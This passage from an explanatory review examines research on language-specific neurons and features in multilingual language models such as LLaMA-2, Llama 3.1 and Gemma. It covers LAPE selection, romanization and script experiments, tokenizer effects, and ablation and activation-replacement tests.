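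Andrylie and colleagues then multiplied the features' directions by the unembedding matrix. Features in shallow layers promoted general tokens, often in English or a mixture of languages. The deeper the layer, the more the promoted tokens belonged to the feature's own language. The researchers chose these features only by when they fired, so the selection did not guarantee that they would promote tokens of the same language. This is good evidence that late language features work partly by raising the logits of tokens in their language.

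The result for shallow features is harder to interpret because their output passes through many more layers before the unembedding. Applying the unembedding to it directly may therefore reveal little about their effect. Andrylie and colleagues see the overall pattern as support for the translation account, partly because features shared by nine or more languages were most common in the early and middle layers. The late features alone would fit the vocabulary account equally well.

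Some of these features are specific to certain kinds of text within a language. According to descriptions written by a language model, one English feature in the last layer responds to parts of formal or factual writing, such as numbers, dates and conjunctions. Another responds to conversation and storytelling, including filler words and hesitations. If these features promote the kind of text they respond to, they help select a style of English as well as English itself. They are still far too general to select a particular word, such as "flower" rather than "tree".

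### Late neurons that choose word forms

Some late neurons help choose between words within a language. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They scored each neuron by its contribution to the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verbs. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

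At the word just before the verb, the highest-scoring neurons were in the last few of the model's 32 layers, and the activations of some depended on the language. The top neuron activated positively for the English pronoun "it" and negatively for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another activated positively at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negatively for plural forms in other languages, such as the German verb "werden". A third responded before forms of "be" in several languages.

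These neurons help choose between "has" and "have", which a general push towards English can't do. So late neurons that respond differently to different languages can still do grammatical work, but LAPE doesn't necessarily select them. A neuron whose activation is positive in English and negative in Russian adds opposite vectors in the two languages. If its gate is open in both, LAPE will count it as firing in both and may miss the difference completely.

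Arora and colleagues also found that a single neuron can have a large effect on an answer. They asked a model for the capital of the state containing a given city, such as Dallas, and changed the strength of one neuron in layer 23. For most of the 50 questions, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital (Austin) to the state (Texas). Rahmanisa and colleagues usually changed dozens or hundreds of neurons at once, so their results don't show whether any single neuron has that much control over the output language.

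### Measuring the direct effect

The most direct test would multiply the output vectors of late language neurons by the unembedding and compare the results for tokens of different languages. Quirke and colleagues did something like this for one German neuron, and Andrylie and colleagues did it for features. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) used the same multiplication on randomly chosen neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. None of these measurements covers the neurons that LAPE selects.

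Avrahamy and colleagues looked for directions with high kurtosis, which strongly affect a few tokens and barely affect the rest. In OLMo-2 7B, the kurtosis of neurons' output over the vocabulary rose sharply early in training and became concentrated in the middle and final layers. This suggests that training makes neurons' outputs more specific to particular tokens.

Neurons that raise every token of a language could each have a very small effect. The last four layers of LLaMA-2 70B have an average of about 940 language neurons per language. If each raised every token of its language by 0.003, together they would supply nearly all of the 3 points in the flower example. An effect that small would not be noticeable in a list of the tokens that a single neuron promotes most.

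A better measurement would use two numbers for each French neuron:

push = average of w · uₜ over French tokens − average over other tokens

spread = standard deviation of w · uₜ over French tokens

The push and the spread both need multiplying by the neuron's usual activation on French text. The push then shows how much the neuron favours French in general, and the spread shows how much it favours some French tokens over others. Each should be combined across neurons before the two are compared. Suppose 200 neurons each have a push of 0.015 and a spread of 0.05, so that each one seems to distinguish between French words more than it promotes French. Their pushes add up to 3. If their preferences among French words are unrelated, their combined spread is only 0.05 × √200, or about 0.7, so as a group they mainly promote French.

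Many tokens appear in both French and English, so the experimenter would have to weight each token by how often it occurs in each language. A fair test would also compare the language neurons with other neurons from the same layers that have similar activations and output sizes, because frequent tokens may have unusual rows in the unembedding matrix that affect the results for all neurons.

A second experiment could measure how much of the effect is direct. The experimenter would remove the French neurons' output from the final residual stream only, so that every later layer still received it, and compare the damage with that from switching the neurons off completely. If the damage were similar, the neurons would mainly change the logits directly. If it were much smaller, most of the effect would come from later layers responding to the neurons' output, as it did for the German neuron in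 Pythia.

This second experiment is unnecessary for neurons in the last layer, because they can only change the logits. But the neurons in the hump around layer 60 of LLaMA-2 70B are twenty layers before the output, so their direct effect on the logits may be only a small part of what they do.

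## Whether language neurons respond to script or to language

Romanization is one of the clearest tests of the two accounts, and researchers have already run it. When a Hindi text is written in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, the vocabulary account predicts that mostly different language neurons will respond, while the translation account predicts that largely the same ones will.

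### Hindi in Latin letters

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B on the same sentences in eleven languages, taken from the translation dataset FLORES+. They used software to convert the nine languages not written in Latin script into Latin letters, once with diacritics, such as the bar in "ā", and once without. They then selected language neurons separately for each version with LAPE, Tang and colleagues' entropy measure.

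To compare two sets of neurons, they divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one. This is the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two sets of 100 neurons have 40 in common, they contain 160 different neurons between them, so their similarity is 0.25.

For most languages, the similarity between native-script and romanized neurons was below 0.3. It was about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. If the sets are equal in size, the two scripts share about 20% of their neurons in the smaller model and 40% in the larger one. Verma and colleagues describe the sets as nearly disjoint, which fits the smaller model better.

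Romanized languages shared almost no language-specific neurons with English, which suggests that Hindi in Latin letters doesn't simply activate the English neurons. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because LAPE favours neurons that fire for only one or two languages, which limits the overlap between any two.

LAPE also scores each neuron by comparing languages, and Verma and colleagues romanized all of them at once. Suppose a neuron fires equally often on all text in Latin letters and never on other text. In the original texts, only English and Spanish use Latin letters, so the neuron's entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, and LAPE may count it as a language neuron for both. When all eleven languages are in Latin letters, its entropy rises to ln 11, or 2.40, and LAPE no longer selects it, even though its response to English hasn't changed. Something like this seems to happen, because Verma and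 colleagues report that LAPE selects some English neurons only with the original texts, although romanization leaves English unchanged. Some of the turnover among Hindi neurons could have the same cause.

Removing the diacritics also changed which neurons LAPE selected. The romanized versions with and without diacritics have the same words and script, yet they shared only slightly more neurons with each other than with the native script. If these neurons responded to script, the two romanized versions should have shared most of them. Sensitivity to particular tokens would better explain the small overlap, since a tokenizer may split "ā" and "a" differently.

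Another possibility is that the models didn't understand the romanized text. To check, Verma and colleagues had the models translate it into English and scored how close the meaning was to a reference translation. Llama 3 8B scored 0.67 on romanized Russian, not far below its 0.75 on Cyrillic. With romanization, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.42 for Hindi and from 0.67 to 0.14 for Japanese. Poor understanding can't explain the low overlap for Russian, but it may explain much of it for Japanese.

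The language neurons for native and romanized text differ largely even in the middle layers, which is a problem for both accounts. In Llama 3.2 1B, overlap between the two sets peaked at about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16. If language neurons did vocabulary work only in the edge layers, those in the middle should not change with the script. The translation account also predicts much more overlap there. But LAPE excludes neurons that respond to a meaning in any language, because they fire too widely. The low overlap therefore shows only that the neurons LAPE selects in the middle layers depend on written form, perhaps because they carry information about it to later layers. It doesn't show that the middle layers as a whole process the two scripts separately.

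### Shuffled words

Verma and colleagues also shuffled the words within each sentence, which disrupts the grammar but keeps almost all the tokens. The sets of neurons stayed much more alike than with romanization, with a similarity of about 0.6 in the larger models. At that similarity, two sets of equal size share 75% of their neurons. Selecting neurons twice therefore doesn't by itself produce the low overlap seen with romanization, although shuffling doesn't change the competition between languages the way romanizing all of them does.

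Language neurons evidently depend little on word order. But this doesn't favour either account, because a shuffled German sentence is still recognisably German and contains the same German words to translate. The overlap was especially high for Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words. If the shuffling relied on spaces, it would have left sentences in these languages almost intact.

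### Replacing Hindi activity with English activity

To find out what the neurons do, Verma and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations on Hindi text with their average activations on English text, and vice versa. They did this separately for neurons that LAPE had selected only with the native script and for those it had selected with both scripts. They measured the effect as the ratio of perplexity after the replacement to perplexity before it, so a ratio of 2 means that perplexity doubled. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token.

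| Text and neurons replaced | Llama 3.2 1B | Random neurons | Llama 3 8B | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, native script only | 0.31 | 0.97 | 7.74 | 0.95 |
| Hindi, both scripts | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| English, native script only | 1.50 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| English, both scripts | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The perplexity ratio of 0.31 for Llama 3.2 1B reflects a change of language rather than better prediction of Hindi. When Verma and colleagues read the model's output after substituting English activations, they found that it had often switched from Hindi to fluent English. English text is more predictable for the model, so its perplexity is lower. In Llama 3 8B, the same substitution raised perplexity almost eightfold, which they attribute to the model sometimes switching to other languages, such as Bengali.

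This explanation works only if the perplexity was measured on text that the model itself generated, because a model predicting English would have higher perplexity on a fixed Hindi sentence. The reported changes also imply that Llama 3.2 1B had a perplexity of about 2,400 on English before any replacement, which is equivalent to choosing among 2,400 equally likely tokens at every step. That is far too high for ordinary English, so the change of language in the output is better evidence than the perplexity ratios.

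Still, in both Llama models, the Hindi neurons that LAPE selected only in the native script had a much larger effect than those it selected in both scripts. But in Gemma 2 2B, replacing the Hindi neurons selected in both scripts more than doubled perplexity, while replacing the native-only ones lowered it by about a third.

In another experiment, Verma and colleagues set to zero the Hindi neurons that LAPE had selected with both normal and shuffled text. Perplexity rose to 2.8 times its usual value in Llama 3.2 1B and 4.3 times in Llama 3 8B, while switching off random neurons barely changed it. The smaller model also began to mix scripts within words. For example, it wrote the Hindi word for "tenants", *kirayedaron*, with "edar" in Latin letters and the rest in Devanagari. The word and its pronunciation were still correct, but some of the tokens were in the wrong script. Switching off random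 neurons did not cause this kind of error.

If the model needed these neurons to find the Hindi word for a concept, switching them off should produce a wrong word or an English one. The model sometimes switched to English, but it also produced mixed words, which suggest that some of the neurons help select tokens after the model has chosen a word. Because the experiment switched off neurons in every layer at once, it can't show that the late-layer neurons were responsible.

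Some language neurons do not depend on written form. Verma and colleagues tested how well each neuron's average activity in a language predicted that language's family, grammar and sound system. The neurons that LAPE selected in both scripts predicted these properties best. With so few languages, some neurons will fit these properties by chance, but the difference appeared in both Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. These neurons are more plausible candidates for representing a language itself, although they had only a small effect on perplexity in the Llama models.

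### Languages that share an alphabet

In LLaMA-2 70B, Spanish and French have more language neurons than Chinese and Japanese, although languages with a script of their own should have the most if these neurons mainly responded to script. Indonesian is the clearest case. It uses the same 26 letters as English, normally without accents, yet Tang and colleagues counted about as many neurons for it (6,106) as for French. Vietnamese has the most distinctive spelling of the Latin-script languages in the study, but only 4,980 neurons.

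A language can therefore have many language-specific neurons without having a distinct script. It may still need distinct tokens, since common Indonesian words and word endings produce different token sequences from English ones.

*Language Arithmetics* found the reverse order in Llama 3.1. Part of the reason may be the choice of languages. That study included six Germanic languages, and a neuron that fires equally for all six has an entropy of at least ln 6, or 1.79, which makes LAPE much less likely to select it. Tang and colleagues' seven languages included few close relatives, so French and Spanish shared their neurons with fewer of the other languages. The counts in the two studies depend as much on which languages were compared as on their scripts.

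The 25% overlap between Chinese and Japanese neurons is better evidence that written form matters, because the two languages are unrelated but share many characters. The overlap also affects what the model writes. Switching off the Japanese neurons in LLaMA-2 70B lowered GPT-4's rating of the Chinese answers from 4.30 to 3.21 out of 10, the largest drop caused by another language's neurons. Switching off the Chinese neurons lowered the rating of the Japanese answers from 2.86 to 2.31, again the largest such drop.

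But the characters may not be the only cause. Chinese and Japanese also share thousands of words through borrowing, and shared characters often have the same meaning in both languages, as with 哲学 ("philosophy"), so a neuron that responds to the characters will often respond to the same concepts. The other 75% of the neurons aren't shared, perhaps partly because Japanese also uses two sets of characters that Chinese lacks.

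### Romanized words inside the model

Models also seem to use Latin letters internally when the text they are producing contains none. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to LLaMA-2 7B as it translated the French word "porte" ("door") into Hindi. The answer is दरवाज़ा, or *darwaza* in Latin letters. Between layers 20 and 29, the most likely tokens included pieces of the romanized word, such as "w" and "aza", before Devanagari tokens replaced them. The researchers call this latent romanization.

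Saji and colleagues then checked how often a romanized piece of the correct word had a probability above 10% in the last ten layers. In Gemma 2 9B, they found such pieces for Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not for Chinese. When the model was about to write the first token of a word, the pieces appeared in no more than 1% of cases in any given layer. For the last token, the figure reached about 20% in most of the languages. Romanization is therefore only an occasional intermediate form.

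The right tokens also appeared one or two layers earlier when the model had to answer in romanized Hindi or Tamil than in the native script. In Gemma 2 9B, native-script tokens appeared only from layer 40 of 42. This suggests that the last layers do extra work to produce the native script after the model has found the word. That work could include selecting Devanagari tokens, which would fit the concentration of language neurons in those layers. But the logit lens shows the layer where tokens become visible, not which neurons produce them, and Saji and colleagues didn't switch off any neurons.

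Another of their experiments supports the translation account. They took vectors from prompts to translate a Hindi word into Italian and copied them into a prompt to translate a different word into Italian. When the vectors came from early enough layers, the model translated the Hindi word instead. The result was almost the same whether the Hindi word was written in Devanagari or Latin letters. So the two spellings appear to lead to the same concept, even if they activate different language neurons.

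Later work shows that a model can also change script without changing language. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, gave Llama 3.1 8B questions in romanized Hindi. When they replaced the outputs of five attention heads at every step with those from the same questions in Devanagari, the model always answered in Devanagari. Replacing only the best three heads, or five random ones, had no effect. The five heads are roughly in the last third of the model. A set of ten heads chosen using Arabic also switched romanized Russian to Cyrillic, so the mechanism isn't specific to one language.

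The existence of these heads suggests that late language neurons don't determine the script on their own. The neurons may send a signal that the heads use, a possibility Gurgurov and colleagues leave open, or they may raise the logits of particular tokens based on the script selected by the heads.

### Separating script from tokens

Romanization changes the script and how the tokenizer splits the text, and it replaces familiar spellings with rarer ones. Other comparisons change fewer of these things.

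| Comparison | Script | Tokens | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Devanagari and Latin letters | Different | Different, often in number too | Same |
| Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin letters | Different | Different, but similar in number | Same |
| Hindi and Urdu | Different | Different | Many shared |
| Hindi and Marathi | Same | Many shared | Fewer shared |
| One text, split in two ways | Same | Different | Same |

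Serbian is useful because people commonly write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so neither script should be unfamiliar to the model. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the two versions of 30 Serbian sentences in Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It measured the Jaccard similarity of the sparse-autoencoder features active at the last token of each sentence. The similarity averaged 0.58 for the same sentence in the two scripts and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. Rephrasing a sentence in the same script gave 0.54, so changing the script made slightly less difference than rephrasing.

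The overlap between scripts also grew with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while the overlap between unrelated sentences fell by half. So larger models seem to represent meaning more independently of script.

Karne's result doesn't contradict that of Verma and colleagues, because Karne counted every active feature, while Verma and colleagues counted only those specific to a language. A model can use mostly the same features for a sentence in two scripts and still have a small group of language neurons that depends on the script. Repeating Karne's comparison with only Serbian language neurons would show whether the low overlap found for Hindi also occurs in a language where both spellings are common.

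Hindi and Urdu would test the reverse of the Chinese and Japanese case. *How Transliterations Improve Crosslingual Alignment* (2024) describes them as mostly mutually intelligible, with a large shared vocabulary, although Hindi uses Devanagari and Urdu the Arabic script. Hindi should share more language neurons with Urdu than with Marathi, a less similar language written in Devanagari, if those neurons respond to language, and more with Marathi if they respond to script or tokens. Verma and colleagues' data include all three languages, so the test would need no new texts.

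Errors in generated Urdu suggest that Urdu script and Devanagari may compete when the model selects output tokens. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) found that DeepSeek, and to a lesser extent GPT and Qwen, sometimes replace characters in Urdu words with Devanagari characters that have the same sound. But DeepSeek also inserts Chinese and Russian words with the right meaning, so the mixing can involve unrelated languages too.

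Splitting the same text in two ways is the only comparison in the table that changes just the tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models cope well with unusual splits, but *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) showed that how well they cope varies by language. Across 27 languages and six tasks, random splits lowered scores by an average of 24% in Llama 3.1 8B, 11% in Qwen3 8B and 10% in Gemma 3 12B. On a science test, much of the loss remained when the new split had almost the same number of tokens as the usual one, so longer input wasn't the only cause.

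Unusual splits also made it harder to match a sentence with its translation by comparing the models' final vectors. Token boundaries therefore affect how a model represents a sentence, even when the script and words stay the same. Ghosh and Jyothi didn't measure language neurons, so it is unclear whether those neurons change too.

To test whether language neurons respond to script or to language, researchers could select Hindi neurons once, on ordinary Devanagari text, and then record how often they fire on the same text split into unusual tokens and on a romanized version. Keeping the set fixed would prevent other languages from changing the selection. If the neurons fired less on the Devanagari text with unusual splits, they would depend on particular tokens. If they fired normally on that text but not on romanized Hindi, they would depend on the script. If they also kept firing on romanized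 Hindi, they would depend on the language.

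## Whether the pattern changes with the model, the tokenizer and the measure

The translation and vocabulary accounts each offer an explanation for two clusters of language neurons, but many models seem to have only the late cluster. This could be due to the models' training, their vocabularies or the methods researchers use to select the neurons.

### Models with only a late cluster

In Llama 3.1 8B, *Language Arithmetics* found most language neurons between the 18th and 29th of the 32 layers, with a peak at the end of that range. Mistral Nemo 12B and two sizes of Aya Expanse gave similar results. The study used LAPE, as Tang and colleagues had for LLaMA-2, but with 21 languages instead of seven. The extra languages don't explain the difference from LLaMA-2. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* applied LAPE to Llama 3.1 8B with Tang and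 colleagues' seven languages and found only 5% of the selected neurons in the first quarter of the layers, compared with roughly 29% in LLaMA-2 70B. The last quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's layers had 67%.

BLOOM is harder to classify. *Language Arithmetics* groups it with LLaMA-2 in the introduction but describes a cluster in the late layers, like Llama 3.1's, in the discussion. Tang and colleagues' counts match the second description. But Kojima and colleagues, using their own measure, found language neurons at both ends of BLOOM models.

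Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, report a cluster of neurons in the late layers of Aya-23 8B and attribute it to balanced multilingual training. They replaced between 25% and 75% of the words in French and Chinese sentences with words from another language, then ranked neurons by how well they detected the mixed sentences. The top 1,000 were mostly in the last five layers, with a spike in the final layer. Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that these are better described as code-mixing neurons. A neuron that fires on all French text, mixed or not, would rank low, so the result doesn't show where Aya-23's French neurons are.

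*Decodable But Not Detachable* proposes a different cause, instruction tuning, which is the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The study compared each neuron's average absolute activation on English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, using instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. Neurons specific to Spanish and Chinese were mainly in the final layers, while those for English and code were spread fairly evenly. The paper suggests that instruction tuning moves the early, language-specific work into processing that all the languages share.

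The study included no base models (models without such tuning), so it can't show that tuning made the difference. Other results suggest that tuning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to have only a late cluster. The versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo in *Language Arithmetics* were base models, yet they had only a late cluster. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, found both clusters in a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on multilingual maths problems. They then trained it further to make its answers in other languages match its English ones, and about 96% of its single-language neurons stayed the same. That training was short, though, and full instruction tuning could change more.

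The even spread of the code neurons is a problem for the vocabulary account. Code has many characteristic tokens, such as brackets and indentation, so output-vocabulary pressure should produce a late cluster for code as well. Another result from *Decodable But Not Detachable* fits the account better. Among 939,008 neurons, none was strongly specific to one group of academic subjects, although a simple classifier could identify the group from the models' activations more than 85% of the time. By the same standard, between 0.65% and 1.14% of each model's neurons were specific to languages or code. Biology and physics texts in English use largely the same tokens, unlike texts in Spanish and Chinese. The paper concludes that specialised neurons form only where the training text differs in its tokens. But Spanish and Chinese also differ in grammar, so tokens aren't the only possible reason.

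### A change within the last few layers

Zhang and colleagues separated neurons specific to one language from those shared by several. They modified LAPE to favour neurons that fire often in at least one language:

score = −Σₖ p′ₖ ln p′ₖ − λ × (highest pₖ)

The first term is the original LAPE, and the second is the neuron's highest firing rate in any language, weighted by λ. They selected the neurons with the lowest 1% of scores, then counted the languages in which each neuron's firing rate exceeded a threshold that only the top 5% of all firing rates passed.

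In the maths-tuned Mistral model, the number of single-language neurons peaked a second time late in the model and then fell. In the last layer, shared neurons became more common, and neurons that fire often in all ten languages were most numerous. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the late stage into two steps, in which the model first moves towards the output language and then maps the result to a vocabulary that the languages share.

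Llama 3.1 8B shows the same shift. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that, by this measure, the number of single-language neurons fell from 314 in the fourth-last layer to 72 in the last, while the number shared by several languages rose from 297 to 504. In Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B, the number of single-language neurons didn't fall, but the number of shared ones rose from 145 to 520.

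Part of this increase could come from the threshold. Neurons in general fire more often in Llama 3.1's last layer, on 48% of tokens compared with an average of 25% across all layers, so they can pass the threshold in more languages. But the same study's own method, which has no minimum firing rate, gives a similar result. With it, the share of language neurons that belong to more than one language rises from 8% in the fourth-last layer to 43% in the last.

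The vocabulary account explains this well. Neurons in the last layer can only change logits, and many tokens occur in several languages, so a neuron that raises the logits of tokens common in both French and Spanish would help with both. If the last layer finished translating into one language, we might expect its neurons to be the most specialised. A supporter of the translation account could reply that the translation finishes a few layers earlier, where single-language neurons are most common.

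### Larger vocabularies and the early cluster

If early language neurons mainly assemble words from tokens, the early cluster should be smaller in models with a larger vocabulary that is divided more evenly between languages, because their tokenizers would split fewer words. The table compares models from separate studies. The firing-rate column covers LAPE and Zhang and colleagues' version of it.

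| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Clusters by firing rate | Clusters by other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 32,000 | Early and late | Early and late |
| Mistral 7B | about 32,000 | Early and late (maths-tuned) | Late (instruction-tuned) |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 8B | about 128,000 | Late | Early and late |
| SmolLM3 3B | about 128,000 | Late, with a smaller early one | Late, with a smaller early one |
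| Mistral Nemo 12B | about 131,000 | Late | – |
| BLOOM | about 250,000 | Late | Early and late |
| Aya Expanse 8B | about 256,000 | Late | Early and late |

The firing-rate column fits the prediction fairly well. The two models with small vocabularies have a clear early cluster, and most of the others do not. But this is an inference from separate studies that used different texts and languages. BLOOM and Aya Expanse also had more balanced training data than LLaMA-2, and Aya Expanse is instruction-tuned, so the vocabulary may not be the cause. Vocabulary size is also a rough guide to fragmentation, because it doesn't show how many tokens each language gets. Qwen3, for example, has about 150,000 tokens but still splits Hindi far more than English.

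Two comparisons avoid some of these problems, and neither supports the vocabulary account. SmolLM3 uses the same tokenizer as Llama 3.1, so both models split text in the same way. Yet 14% of the neurons that LAPE selects in SmolLM3 are in the first quarter of the layers, nearly three times Llama 3.1's share. Something other than the tokenizer must explain that difference. The second comparison is between languages within Llama 3.1, where Tibetan and Chinese neurons were the most concentrated in the late layers. On the vocabulary account, Tibetan should have one of the clearest early clusters, because it is probably among the most fragmented of the 21 languages in *Language Arithmetics*.

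The last column of the table is a further problem for the idea that large vocabularies removed the early language neurons. If they had, no measure should find many of them. Yet Tezuka and Inoue, using a correlation-based measure, report that language neurons lie mainly in the first and last few layers of their models, which include Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have the same tokenizer and nearly the same design, so the different result probably comes from the measure. The measure probably also explains the difference in BLOOM, where Kojima and colleagues' measure finds an early cluster that LAPE doesn't.

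Harrasse and colleagues trained 12-layer models using a tokenizer trained evenly across languages. The models' features were still most language-specific in the first and last layers, whatever the share of English in the training text. A model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, showed the same pattern. So language-specific features can cluster in the early layers without an English-centred tokenizer or a dominant language. This counts against the idea that early language-specific processing exists mainly to convert other languages into English. It doesn't refute the vocabulary account, because an evenly trained tokenizer still splits words, especially Arabic ones.

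The 4-layer models lacked this curve, and Harrasse and colleagues suspect that these models were too small to develop it. The curve did appear in Llama 3.2 1B. Andrylie and colleagues found language-specific features in that model mostly in the middle and late layers, but they kept only features that fired on more than 10% of a language's tokens. Harrasse and colleagues weighted features by how often they fire but set no such minimum. A feature for a single French token could therefore count as language-specific in their curve but not in Andrylie and colleagues' selection. This could explain why the early-layer cluster appears in only one of the studies, although the two methods also divide the model's activity into features differently.

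Chinese LLaMA-2 7B would allow a better test of the tokenizer's effect. Its developers added about 20,000 tokens to LLaMA-2's vocabulary, mainly for Chinese, and trained the model further on Chinese text. If early Chinese neurons assemble characters from bytes, this model should have fewer of them than the original LLaMA-2 7B. The French neurons would be a control, because French gained few new tokens. Trinley and colleagues included this model in other experiments but counted neurons by layer only in Aya-23.

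### How the selection rule shapes the clusters

LAPE selects language neurons from a fixed share of a model's neurons, usually 1%, so a model with twice as many highly selective neurons wouldn't get twice as many language neurons. If the extra selective neurons were in the late layers, they would fill places that early neurons would otherwise have filled. The early cluster in Llama 3.1 could therefore look small because its late neurons are more selective than LLaMA-2's, even if the early ones are much the same. Using the same absolute cutoff for every model would show whether the early cluster is actually smaller.

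The size of the selection also affects comparisons between languages. The lead of non-Latin scripts that *Language Arithmetics* reports for Llama 3.1 holds when LAPE selects the top 1% but largely disappears at 5%:

| Language | Neurons, top 1% | Neurons, top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 1,492 | 5,687 |
| Hindi | 781 | 3,199 |
| Chinese | 681 | 2,286 |
| Korean | 556 | 1,484 |
| Maltese | 617 | 5,043 |
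| Afrikaans | 455 | 3,803 |
| Danish | 431 | 3,344 |
| English | 61 | 151 |

At 5%, Danish has more language neurons than Chinese and over twice as many as Korean. Tibetan, Maltese and Afrikaans have the most, and all three probably had little training text. So the larger counts may reflect scarce training data more than script or fragmentation, and the 1% counts are weak evidence for the vocabulary account.

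The minimum firing rate could also help create the two clusters. LAPE uses one threshold for the whole model, but neurons at different depths fire at different rates. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average neuron fires on 38% of tokens in the first layer, 16% just past the middle, where the rate is lowest, and 48% in the last layer. A middle-layer neuron is therefore less likely to pass the threshold, however selective it is. This biases LAPE towards the first and last layers for reasons unrelated to translation or vocabulary.

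The bias can't be the whole explanation, because the early layers of Llama 3.1 have high firing rates but few language neurons. A better check is a measure with no minimum firing rate, which is what *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* developed. For each neuron, it compares the full distributions of activations in two languages, k and m:

overlap(k, m) = ∫ min(pₖ(v), pₘ(v)) dv

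Here pₖ(v) is the probability density of activation v in language k. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. If a neuron's activations were spread evenly between 0 and 1 in French and between 0.8 and 1.8 in Spanish, the overlap would be 0.2. LAPE would show no difference between the languages, since the neuron always fires in both.

The method then splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible, and assigns the neuron to the language or languages in the smaller group. In Llama 3.1 8B, it keeps a neuron if no language in one group overlaps by more than 40% with any language in the other. Of the single-language neurons it finds, 80% are in the last quarter of the layers and 5% are in the first quarter. The late cluster is stronger than with LAPE, so the firing-rate threshold doesn't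 create it. The study didn't include LLaMA-2, so we don't know whether that model's large early cluster would also appear with this method.

### Neurons that are less active in one language

The new method also finds neurons that LAPE can't, especially for English. Of the 188 neurons it assigns to English alone in Llama 3.1 8B, 70% have a negative average activation on English text. Many of them are more active in the other languages. LAPE treats such neurons as inactive in English and finds only 61 English neurons.

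To test their importance, the researchers replaced the neurons' activations on English text with the average for the other six languages. Replacing the 188 neurons raised the loss on English by 1.47 nats, while replacing LAPE's 61 raised it by 0.004. As a control, they shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. Averaged over the seven languages, this had about 1% of the effect, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the damage.

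Setting the 188 neurons to zero raised the loss by only 0.011, because their normal activations in English are already close to zero. Experiments that switch neurons off this way can therefore miss neurons that matter. Setting neurons to zero also had too little effect in *Language Arithmetics*, which had to set Llama 3.1's English neurons to −1 to stop it answering in English. That is well below −0.28, the lowest value this model's gate can produce, so the intervention did more than switch the neurons off.

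These results weaken the argument that English has few language neurons because the shared space is close to English. Part of the shortage comes from counting only positive activations. With the new method, English has nearly as many single-language neurons as Vietnamese (199) and Japanese (247), but far fewer than French (780) or Indonesian (915).

Negative values also complicate the vocabulary account, because LAPE measures only the gate, one of the two numbers whose product determines what a neuron adds. Averaged over all neurons, this product is positive almost exactly half of the time in every layer of Llama 3.1, whatever the firing rate. So a high firing rate on French text doesn't show that a neuron usually raises the logits of French tokens, even if its output vector points towards them. The neuron could lower them just as often. The sign of the product may be more consistent for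 language neurons than for the average neuron, but testing this would require measuring the product.

### Neurons that fire but may not be needed

Both explanations assume that language neurons do something the model depends on. Le and Li tested this in LLaMA-2 7B by setting neurons to zero. They compared LAPE's neurons with the same number of random ones and with a set chosen by their own method, CRANE. CRANE works backwards from the model's output to estimate how much each neuron contributed, then selects those whose contribution is unusually large on some texts in one language but not in other languages.

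| Neurons set to zero | Vietnamese reading comprehension | Chinese exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 34.7% |
| LAPE, for the tested language | 38.3% | 34.1% |
| Random | 36.0% | 31.7% |
| CRANE, for the tested language | 22.3% | 33.1% |

Disabling the neurons that LAPE selected did less damage than disabling random ones, in both Chinese and Vietnamese. Random sets can do more damage because they include some neurons that the model uses for every language. CRANE found neurons that are necessary for the model's performance in Vietnamese, but disabling its Chinese set also did less damage than disabling the random set.

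The tests were multiple-choice, so the model didn't have to write in Vietnamese or Chinese. Neurons that only help select Chinese output tokens would therefore matter little. The results are compatible with that role for late neurons, but harder to reconcile with either explanation of the early cluster. If the early neurons assembled Vietnamese words or mapped them into a shared space, switching them off should make a Vietnamese text harder to understand. However, the model wasn't very good at these tests to begin with, and guessing would give 25%, so its scores had limited room to fall.

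The neurons that LAPE selects matter more in Llama 3.1 8B, at least for some languages. When *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* replaced the activations of the Japanese neurons with their average in other languages, accuracy on Japanese maths problems fell by 23.6 percentage points. The same test for French lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, although LAPE had selected almost as many neurons.

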